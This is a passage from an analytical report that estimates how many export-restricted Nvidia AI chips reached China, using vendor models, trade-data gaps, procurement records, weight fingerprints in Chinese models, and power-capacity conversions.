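Instead of modeling the cloud pathway, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, and divides its resale estimate by that share. For 2024 the result is 118,000 ÷ 0.82 = 144,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. The ends of the interval give 123,000 and 207,000, so this share affects the estimate far less than sales per vendor does.

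The 82% is a judgment. Epoch AI argues that China has a robust open market for these chips and that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. The second argument is weaker than it looks. Vendors have to find customers, which makes them visible to reporters, so the known cases would mostly involve middlemen even if many companies were quietly importing chips for themselves. Epoch AI acknowledges that vendors are more visible.

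### Counting online listings

Grunewald and Fist also tried a check that doesn't use the vendor model. They searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s: the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. After checking each result by hand, they had 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had, on average about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying these averages to every listing gives:

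- Servers: 57 × 1,200 = 68,400 chips.
- Cards: 75 × 400 = 30,000 chips.
- Total: 98,400, or about 100,000 chips as of December 2024.

The average of 1,200 chips per server listing is hard to believe. At eight chips per server, that is 150 servers, which would cost $45 million at the $300,000 price from the Journal's investigation. The 57 server listings together would then represent about $2.6 billion of unsold stock. A vendor selling 50 chips a month, in line with the "dozens" the Journal reported, would need two years to sell 1,200.

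Sellers have reason to exaggerate their stock, since a large one makes them look established. Many may hold none at all. In November 2026 a Washington Post correspondent asked for Blackwell chips at the Huaqiangbei market in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The seller made a few calls and quoted about $3 million for a server. Several brokers like this could advertise the same supplier's chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that people familiar with the trade have warned that many sellers advertising online may be middlemen or scammers.

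One vendor can also post the same chips several times. If about 70 vendors posted the 132 listings, and each vendor's listings all referred to the same stock, the total would drop to around 50,000. Other errors push the total down, because the largest deals probably never appear on these sites and the search covered only two chip models. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

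The 100,000 is not confirmation of the 140,000, because the listings describe chips on offer at one moment, while the vendor model estimates sales over a year. If vendors really held 100,000 chips and restocked every month, they would sell 1.2 million a year. A better comparison is a Chinese start-up founder's guess, which Grunewald and Fist take from the Financial Times, that more than 100,000 H100s were in China in 2024. That guess is about chips that had already arrived, though it is one person's impression.

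### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's advanced chips worth at least $1 billion had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Reuters, which published Singh's article, could not verify the finding. Nvidia responded that building data centers with smuggled products makes no technical or financial sense, because the company provides service and support only for authorized products.

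The Financial Times also found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip and widely available. Epoch AI took this to mean that 55% of the chips were B200s and converted the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. The result depends on the price and the chip mix, as it did in the Supermicro case:

| Assumption | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's conversion, 55% B200 | $41,700 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
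| 55% B200 at $61,100, the rest at $37,500 | $50,500 | 19,800 | 36,500 |
| All B200 at $61,100 | $61,100 | 16,400 | 41,400 |
| All H100-class at $37,500 | $37,500 | 26,700 | 26,700 |

The Financial Times found a Chinese black-market price of $61,100 for a B200, and the Journal's 2024 server price works out to $37,500 for one-eighth of a server. Epoch AI's price is about 30% higher than its own manufacturer prices would give for the same mix of chips. Grunewald and Fist also found a median markup of 30% in press reports, but the Financial Times put the B200 markup nearer 50%. Using the higher markup would lower Epoch AI's estimate of 44,000 H100e by perhaps a sixth.

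One Shanghai company, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the sales, at prices of up to $500,000 per server (Business Today, 2025). At $500,000 each, that is about 800 servers, or 6,400 chips, in about three months. The CNAS range assumes a vendor sells at most 1,000 chips a month, less than half the rate these figures imply.

Some of these chips may already be in the diversion count. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China during these three months, and the Financial Times repeatedly described Supermicro products as popular on the black market. Epoch AI could not determine how much the two sets overlap.

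### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI kept the CNAS inputs for 2024 and made three changes to the model.

First, Epoch AI let sales differ between vendors. Grunewald and Fist drew one average sales figure per simulation and applied it to all 75 vendors, so in some runs every vendor was tiny and in others every vendor was huge. A single shared draw gives a 90% interval of about 21,000 to 650,000 chips. Drawing a separate figure for each vendor makes the interval too narrow, about 150,000 to 260,000, because large and small vendors cancel out. Epoch AI chose an approach between these two. A market-wide shock, such as a crackdown or a surge in demand, raises or lowers all vendors' sales together, and each vendor's sales also vary independently.

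Letting each vendor's sales vary separately narrows the range of the estimate and raises its median. A lognormal distribution with the CNAS range has a median of 1,565 chips per vendor but a mean of about 2,690, because a few very large vendors pull the mean up. When vendors vary separately, their combined sales come close to the number of vendors times the mean.

Second, it raised the ceiling on sales per vendor during the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, to account for companies like Gate of the Era. The new ceiling is 40,000 chips a year, which only 1% of draws exceed. At Epoch AI's price of $41,700 per chip, Gate of the Era's $400 million comes to 9,600 chips in a quarter, or 38,400 a year, just under the ceiling.

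Third, Epoch AI split 2025 into the periods before, during and after the ban. Drawing the three periods independently would understate the uncertainty in the year's total, because a high draw for one period would often offset a low draw for another. Epoch AI therefore multiplied sales in all three periods by a shared random factor, which is about 1.65 at one standard deviation above the middle. It also widened the 2025 range to 20 to 200 vendors, because reporters published fewer counts that year.

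A hand calculation shows roughly how much these choices matter. It leaves out the raised ceiling and takes the H100e per chip from Epoch AI's published totals for each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors (midpoint) | 75.5 | 63 |
| H100e per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| H100e if vendors average 1,565 chips | 135,000 | 207,000 |
| H100e if vendors average 2,690 chips | 233,000 | 355,000 |

The lower average gives about 340,000 H100e for the two years, and the higher one gives almost 590,000. Epoch AI's published resale estimate is 700,000, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The raised ceiling probably explains part of the remaining difference. The number of vendors fell slightly in this calculation, so the growth from 2024 to 2025 comes entirely from B200s replacing older chips.

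The 2025 inputs roughly match the Financial Times figure. If 63 vendors each sell 1,565 chips a year, they sell about 25,000 in three months, close to the 24,000 that Epoch AI derived from the newspaper's $1 billion. But the $1 billion is a minimum and covers a period of unusually strong demand, so it rules out the lowest part of the range for those months and does little to limit the upper end.

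Epoch AI's median estimate from the resale market is higher than the 530,000 from its diversion model, but Epoch AI gives it less weight in the combined estimate because most of the vendor evidence lacks the specific quantities found in indictments.

### Prices since the end of 2025

The vendor inputs cover 2024 and 2025, and the market has changed since, most clearly for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip. An eight-chip B300 server sold for about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026.

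| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (under $600,000) | Reuters |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | Reuters |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | Financial Times |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | Washington Post |

The April figures come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, and the mid-2026 figure comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Reuters' sources attributed the April rise to a crackdown that had dried up black-market supply, especially after the Supermicro prosecution in March, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. A price rise alone doesn't show whether smuggling increased or decreased, because a squeeze on supply means fewer smuggled chips, while higher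 demand gives smugglers a reason to bring in more.

Converting dollars into chips has also become riskier. $1 billion of sales would mean roughly 14,000 B300s at the late 2025 price, but under 2,700 at $3 million per server. An anonymous trader told the New York Post in November that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month from B300s and other chips, according to Hindustan Times. If that means revenue, and all of it came from B300 servers at $3 million each, they sold five servers, or 40 chips, a month, which is near the bottom of the CNAS range of 17 to 1,000. At the late 2025 price, the same revenue would have meant about 200 chips.

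## What do customs records, tenders and traces left by the chips show?

The diversion and resale estimates rely on what prosecutors allege and what dealers claim. Analysts can check both against customs records, public purchasing notices, machines that turn up in China, and numerical traces in the AI models that Chinese companies publish. They can use this evidence without guessing a detection rate, but most of it covers only a small part of the trade.

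### Two records of the same trade

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures should match, and comparing them is known as mirror statistics. Juniewicz's September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, citing The Indian Express, dates the suspected smuggling to April 2024 through June 2025.

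Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which could stop the shipment, but little reason to lie to Chinese customs, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China. According to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), customs officers at Malaysia's main airport seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million on October 15, 2026, that had been declared as electric components. If the servers had reached China and been declared accurately there, China would have recorded server imports with no matching Malaysian server exports.

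Honest records can disagree too, for several reasons:

- **Shipping costs.** Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. Even if these added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would grow by only $60 million, about 2% of the gap.
- **Country of origin.** Customs services generally credit an import to the country that made the goods, and an export to its last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong distributor, who sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia.
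- **Re-exports and transit.** Some countries list re-exported goods separately from their own products, and most leave out goods that only pass through. A server that changes planes in a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures.
- **Broad customs codes.** The international customs heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops and ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and a separate heading, 8473, covers parts. An exporter might file a board of chips under parts while the importer files it under computers.

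Shipping costs are far too small to explain the gap. Origin rules and transit could explain much more of it, and two national totals aren't enough to rule them out. It would help to check whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore were large enough to account for the gap, but that wouldn't show whether the servers were legal, since smuggled ones could take the same route. Legal trade was also substantial in this period, because H20 imports were lawful until April 2025, and some of those chips may have arrived in servers assembled in Malaysia. Juniewicz's "consistent with" is about as strong a claim as the totals support.

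Origin rules can also hide smuggling. If smugglers took a server built in Taiwan through Malaysia, a truthful Chinese import declaration would list Taiwan as the origin, and the server would not add to the Malaysian gap.

If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI chips, the prices from the diversion and resale estimates would convert it as follows:

| Assumed chips | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
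|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Half H100-class, half B200 | $31,250 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| All B200 | $37,500 | 85,000 | 216,000 |
| 55% B200, at resale prices | $41,700 | 77,000 | 141,000 |

These results are between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025. The all-B200 row is the least likely, because much of the trade took place in 2024, when most smuggled chips were older models. These chips should not be added to the earlier totals, because some may already be included in them. For example, the Financial Times' $1 billion of sales falls within the same period and may include servers that came through Malaysia.

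The gap is more useful for checking the low end of the earlier estimates. Epoch AI's diversion model allows for as few as 180,000 H100e in total. If Malaysia accounted for at least 128,000, and the alleged Supermicro scheme sent at least 70,000 more through a different country, those two routes alone would exceed that minimum.

### Where customs data place the chips

Epoch AI also uses customs data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Its AI Chip Imports database, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

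Any estimate of this kind has to solve two problems. The first is double counting. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Thailand appears as an import twice, so the estimator has to subtract what each country sent on:

chips in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production kept at home

Smuggling makes this calculation wrong. If a server enters Malaysia declared as a server and leaves declared as "electric components", it is not subtracted and still counts as being in Malaysia.

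The other problem is that customs records list chips by their dollar value, and a dollar buys more computing power in newer chips. Using one price per unit of computing power for every year would therefore understate the share of computing power bought by countries that got most of their chips recently.

Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI's data put Malaysia's imports of Nvidia AI chips at 275,000 in 2024 and 2025. The 77,000 to 128,000 chips in the table above would be 28% to 47% of those imports. If the gap consists of smuggled chips and Malaysia recorded them as imports, a large part of what looks like Malaysia's computing power is in China. But the 275,000 would not include servers that only passed through a free trade zone, so the percentages are upper limits.

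Even a correct location doesn't identify the user. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share.

### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Servers with Nvidia chips often go to Malaysia from Taiwan, where much of the assembly takes place, and Taiwan's export figures attracted attention early in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives these monthly values for shipments of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI:

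| Month in 2025 | Shipments from Taiwan |
|---|---|
| January | $1.12 billion |
| February | $0.63 billion |
| March | $1.96 billion |
| April | $2.74 billion |

The four months come to $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024. Investigators can use a surge like this to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it how many chips went on to China. Buyers had a lawful reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses from May 15. Data center construction was also using large amounts of hardware. ByteDance's later B200 project in Malaysia, at over $2.5 billion, is almost as large as April's total.

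The figures depend on which goods the analyst includes. An earlier article in Tom's Hardware, which also uses data from Taiwan's International Trade Administration, counts "computer systems" and puts March 2025 at $1.87 billion. The two March 2025 values are only 5% apart, but the growth rates differ much more because the starting values do. The earlier article gives $3.4 million for March 2023, while the later one reports a 3,400% increase since then, which implies about $56 million, 16 times as much. The percentages in the headlines reflect the small starting value more than they reflect smuggling.

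Nvidia's accounts don't help much in tracing the shipments, because the company now reports revenue by the customer's billing address, not by where the goods go. Chris McGuire noted in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world in AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. He takes this as a sign that Chinese demand moved to these countries. The ranking would be the same whether Chinese customers were renting compute there or smuggling the chips out.

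### Tenders and shipping records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Counting only chips named in the records, it found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The buyers got the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

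C4ADS also searched trade data from Southeast Asia and identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 to 540 chips.

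These totals are in the millions, although *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the C4ADS findings in terms of billions. The only figure in the billions in C4ADS's summary is the $4.6 billion of chips that Megaspeed imported. That figure covers everything the company bought, and C4ADS does not estimate how much of it went to China.

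C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". The tender search covers about six months and only public institutions, while private companies don't have to publish what they buy. The trade search finds a shipment only if the paperwork names the chip. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates with open sources, describes goods flown from Malaysia to China as a "GeForce NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line and the H100 is a data center chip. A search for "H100" would catch that label but miss servers declared as electric components.

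The $13.4 million is about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures. That percentage can't be used as a detection rate to scale up the C4ADS count, because the two dollar figures cover different routes and some of the gap may not be smuggling. Even as a minimum, the C4ADS count relies on accurate paperwork, and some of the universities' chips may be refurbished older ones.

### Machines found in China

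Serial numbers can link a machine found in China to a particular sale. After a rack of 72 GB300 chips was found in a Shanghai data center, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally as a sample in late 2025, with export permits and a signed agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte later made smaller deliveries to the same customer.

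This evidence is much stronger than a trade gap because it establishes the chip, the seller, the first buyer and the final location. It covers only 72 chips, or about 180 H100e. Gigabyte could trace them because it had the serial numbers, which outsiders rarely see. The case took about a year to surface, which supports the view that many shipments from late 2025 are still undiscovered.

The security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* also describes the chips as exposed on the network. Thirty-two chips would fill four servers and equal about 80 H100e. The finding is good evidence that a Chinese carrier had access to restricted chips. The chips may not have been in China, since carriers can run equipment abroad and network addresses may not reliably indicate location.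 The finding also doesn't show who imported them. Estimating a national total from it would require knowing how many of China's B300s are visible from outside, and most operators try to keep theirs hidden.

### Fingerprints in model weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, looked for traces of restricted chips in Chinese AI models. The report, revised on November 12, 2026, analyzes models whose developers have published the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers.

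Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking starting values. Training changes most of them, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. The values come from a generator that turns one number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, divides this work among parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on the chip's processing units, so the same sequence lands in different places on different chips. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

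Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 of these processing units. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, looking for ones that reproduced the surviving values. Six models matched Blackwell layouts:

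| Developer | Model | Matching chips | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows identical |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | none reported |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | all 13 rows reproduced |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | none reported |
| MiniMax | M3 | B200 or B300 | none reported |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | none reported |

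With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above the mean. That is plausible, since the largest of six trillion draws from a bell curve is typically a little over 7 standard deviations above it. The best results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

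The physical tests support this. A B300 reproduced most of V4-Flash's selected rows exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that DePue tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

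AMD's MI300X chip can match the Blackwell layouts with half or more of its 304 processing units switched off. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. Using the MI300X would hardly help the companies, because the US also restricts its sale to China.

Outside checks are still limited. Soha's Vietnamese article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but does not name them. DePue published the code, but as of mid-November the public files lacked data for V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by then. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies.

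The method identifies the chip that created the starting values. A developer could create them on one machine and train on another, and according to DePue's report, the result "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The method also can't determine where the chip was or who owned it. In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained GB300 servers and had used others in Thailand, according to Outlook India. Kimi K3's weights would look the same whether it was trained on the servers Moonshot allegedly obtained or on those in Thailand.

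For older models, the method can't distinguish legal chips from restricted ones, because the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, leaves the same fingerprint as the H100. A developer may also have access to Blackwell chips even if its models don't show a Blackwell fingerprint. The newest Alibaba model that DePue examined matches Hopper chips, although Megaspeed appears to have bought Blackwell GB300s to rent to Alibaba.

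DePue also estimated that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These numbers are based on assumptions about each run's length, efficiency and amount of training data, not on the fingerprints. A run that took twice as long as assumed would have needed half as many chips, and the total double-counts any chips used for two runs in succession. The Vanguard reports that DePue's team is not confident in the estimates.

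If the figure of 12,000 chips is accurate, they equal about 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Megaspeed brought more GB300s than that into Malaysia in November 2025 alone, apparently to rent out. A single rented data center could therefore have supplied all five runs, and the fingerprints are consistent with any of the published smuggling totals.

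## How is a number of chips converted into data center capacity?

Smuggled chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e therefore implies a certain number of megawatts of data center capacity in China, which analysts can calculate by multiplying a few factors. Most of these factors come from manufacturers' specifications, so they are far more certain than the detection rate. But the specifications describe full racks at maximum power, and real data centers often run well below that.

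### From one chip to a whole building

The calculation starts from thermal design power (TDP), the rated maximum power of one chip. Nvidia lists a TDP of up to 700 watts (W) for the standard H100. The rest of the server also draws power, and so do the switches between servers, the machines for storage and management, and the building's cooling and lighting. The building also loses some electricity in converting the grid's voltage. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of AI data centers, has one factor for each of these layers:

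- server power per chip = TDP × server overhead
- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the capacity for all the computing equipment in a data center, including networking and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a site uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE is facility power divided by IT power.

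Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip. Its default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Server overhead depends on the chip. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100s and Nvidia gives its maximum power as 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so for one H100:

- Server power: 10.2 kW ÷ 8 = 1.275 kW, which makes the server overhead 1.275 ÷ 0.7 = 1.82.
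- IT power: 1.275 kW × 1.14 = 1.45 kW.
- Facility power: 1.45 kW × 1.2 = 1.74 kW, or 1.45 kW × 1.4 = 2.03 kW.

The chip accounts for only 34% to 40% of facility power. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) confirms that the H200 has the same 700 W TDP, so these figures also apply to it.

Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives the B200 a TDP of up to 1,000 W, and Nvidia lists the eight-chip DGX B200 server at about 14.3 kW. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks use a faster version with a TDP of 1,200 W. Epoch AI puts the server overhead of those racks at 1.53.

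| Per chip | H100 | B200 | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | 0.70 kW | 1.00 kW | 1.20 kW |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.53 |
| Server power | 1.28 kW | 1.79 kW | 1.84 kW |
| IT power | 1.45 kW | 2.04 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 1.74 kW | 2.45 kW | 2.51 kW |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 2.03 kW | 2.85 kW | 2.93 kW |

The overhead of one server type doesn't apply to another. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses the GB200 rack's combined server and IT overhead, a factor of 1.74. Using that factor for an H100 would give 1.22 kW of IT power, which is 16% too low.

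### Checking the factors

Many of the servers in the smuggling cases came from Supermicro and other makers, not from Nvidia's own DGX line. They hold the same chips, but their fans, processors and power supplies can differ, so the DGX figures are an approximation.

Nvidia's (2023) design guide for a cluster of 127 DGX H100 servers provides a check on the IT overhead. It lists a peak load of about 1,442 kW for the whole cluster, of which the servers account for 1,295 kW, or 90%, so the IT overhead is 1.11. Network switches make up about 8% of the load and storage 1.5%, although the storage figure is only a typical example. Clusters with more storage or more layers of switches would come closer to 1.14.

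Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 megawatts (MW) for a block of eight GB200 racks, or 576 chips. That is 2.08 kW per chip, even closer to the 2.09 kW that Epoch AI's factors give in the table. Epoch AI took its 1.14 factor from this same reference design, so the match only confirms the arithmetic.

Peak PUE is less certain because it depends on the building. Epoch AI's 1.4 is the average of a mean of 1.44 from an Uptime Institute survey of data centers of at least 30 MW and a figure of 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for a typical data center that rents space to AI companies. Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher than the yearly average because cooling works hardest on hot days. The known buyers of smuggled chips include universities, start-ups and resellers, so 1.4 probably fits them better than 1.2. A large Chinese technology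 company with modern buildings could be nearer 1.2.

PUE also depends on where the cooling takes place. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) notes that the fans inside a server share its meter, so their power counts as computing power. A building full of fan-cooled servers can therefore have a lower PUE than one with liquid cooling and still use more power per chip. Epoch AI's method accounts for this correctly only if its server overhead and peak PUE are for the same kind of cooling.

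### A smuggled stock in megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 169,000 chips in 2024, 83% of them H100s or H200s, and 280,000 in 2025, split about evenly between those models and Blackwells. Over the two years, that is roughly 280,000 H100-class chips, 140,000 Blackwells and 29,000 older A100s. An illustrative stock of 300,000 H100-class and 150,000 B200-class chips rounds up the two larger groups and leaves out the A100s, which would add only a few percent to the power. At 2.5 H100e per B200, this stock equals 675,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median.

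- H100-class: 300,000 × 1.45 kW = 436 MW.
- B200-class: 150,000 × 2.04 kW = 306 MW.
- IT power: 742 MW, or 0.74 gigawatts (GW).
- Facility power: 0.89 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1.04 GW at 1.4.

A single very large campus could hold that much. According to Epoch AI's list of AI data centers, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has 636 MW. The smuggled chips are presumably spread over many smaller sites.

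The example combines figures for two versions of the Blackwell chip. The 2.5 H100e figure is for the faster 1,200 W version. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200 supports the lower figure of 2.3 once the advertised speed is halved, because that speed assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. A consistent calculation would use either 2.3 H100e and 2.04 kW per chip or 2.5 H100e and 2.09 kW, and the choice changes the IT power of this stock by only 8 MW.

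The type of H100 matters a little more. Nvidia also sells the H100 NVL, a plug-in card with 84% of the speed and a TDP of 350 to 400 W. More than half of the online listings that Grunewald and Fist found were for single cards, and some may have been plug-in models. If a fifth of the 300,000 H100-class chips were NVL cards at 400 W, with the same overheads, the stock would need about 37 MW (5%) less IT power.

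### Older formulas and shortcuts

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its separate database of GPU clusters, uses an earlier formula:

facility power = TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

Epoch AI describes the 1.82 multiplier as covering processors, network switches and storage. But the DGX H100 server alone, at 10.2 kW for 5.6 kW of chips, already gives 1.82, which leaves nothing for the switches and storage outside the server. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the database, used 2.03, which matches Nvidia's 127-server cluster (1,442 kW ÷ 711 kW of chips). The change to 1.82 therefore appears to have left out the equipment between servers.

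The older formula also uses an average PUE instead of a peak one. Pilz and colleagues took a US government estimate of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in 2023 and extended the trend to get 1.10 for 2025. This 1.14 is unrelated to the IT overhead of 1.14. An average PUE is suitable for estimating yearly electricity use, but it understates the capacity a site needs on a hot day.

There is a still simpler method. Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 2.5 to get the facility power of all AI chips sold worldwide, about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The chips in the illustrative stock have a combined TDP of 360 MW, so the formulas can be compared directly:

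| Formula | Total multiplier on TDP | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sheet server power × 1.14 × peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | 2.47–2.88 | 0.89–1.04 GW |
| Epoch AI's shortcut | 2.5 | 0.90 GW |
| GB200 rack factors (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) | 2.44 | 0.88 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues (2.03 × 1.10) | 2.23 | 0.80 GW |
| Older formula as now documented (1.82 × 1.10) | 2.00 | 0.72 GW |

The top and bottom rows of the table differ by 0.32 GW for the same chips, so anyone comparing published power estimates should check which formula each uses before concluding that they assume different numbers of chips.

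Pilz and colleagues compared their formula's estimates with the power that some owners had reported and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the formula ranks clusters well, but it doesn't show which multiplier is right, because estimates that were all 25% too low would have the same correlation.

### From megawatts back to chips

Analysts who know a site's power but not its contents can run the calculation in reverse:

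number of chips = IT power ÷ (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

A site with 100 MW of IT power can power about 69,000 H100s or 49,000 B200s. If the 100 MW is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, only 71 MW is available as IT power, and both numbers fall by 29%. News reports often give a site's megawatts without specifying whether they are IT power or facility power.

A site's listed power may be the capacity of its wiring rather than the power it needs. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* discusses a small site with a listed power of 180 kW, where computing equipment accounted for 54.5 kW. Reading the 180 kW as measured power would imply a PUE of 3.3, far too high for a modern data center. More likely, 180 kW was the capacity of the wiring, including room for expansion, and the site probably needed about 68 kW. In that case, converting 180 kW into chips would give more than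 2.5 times the right number.

### Capacity and consumption

The smuggled chips need 0.9 to 1.0 GW of capacity, but their actual electricity use is lower. Operators generally contract with utilities for the highest demand their equipment could theoretically reach, as *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, even though average demand is much lower.

Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The illustrative stock would therefore draw an average of 0.53 to 0.83 GW, or roughly 4.7 to 7.3 terawatt-hours a year. Treating this average as capacity when converting back to chips would undercount them by 20% to 40%.

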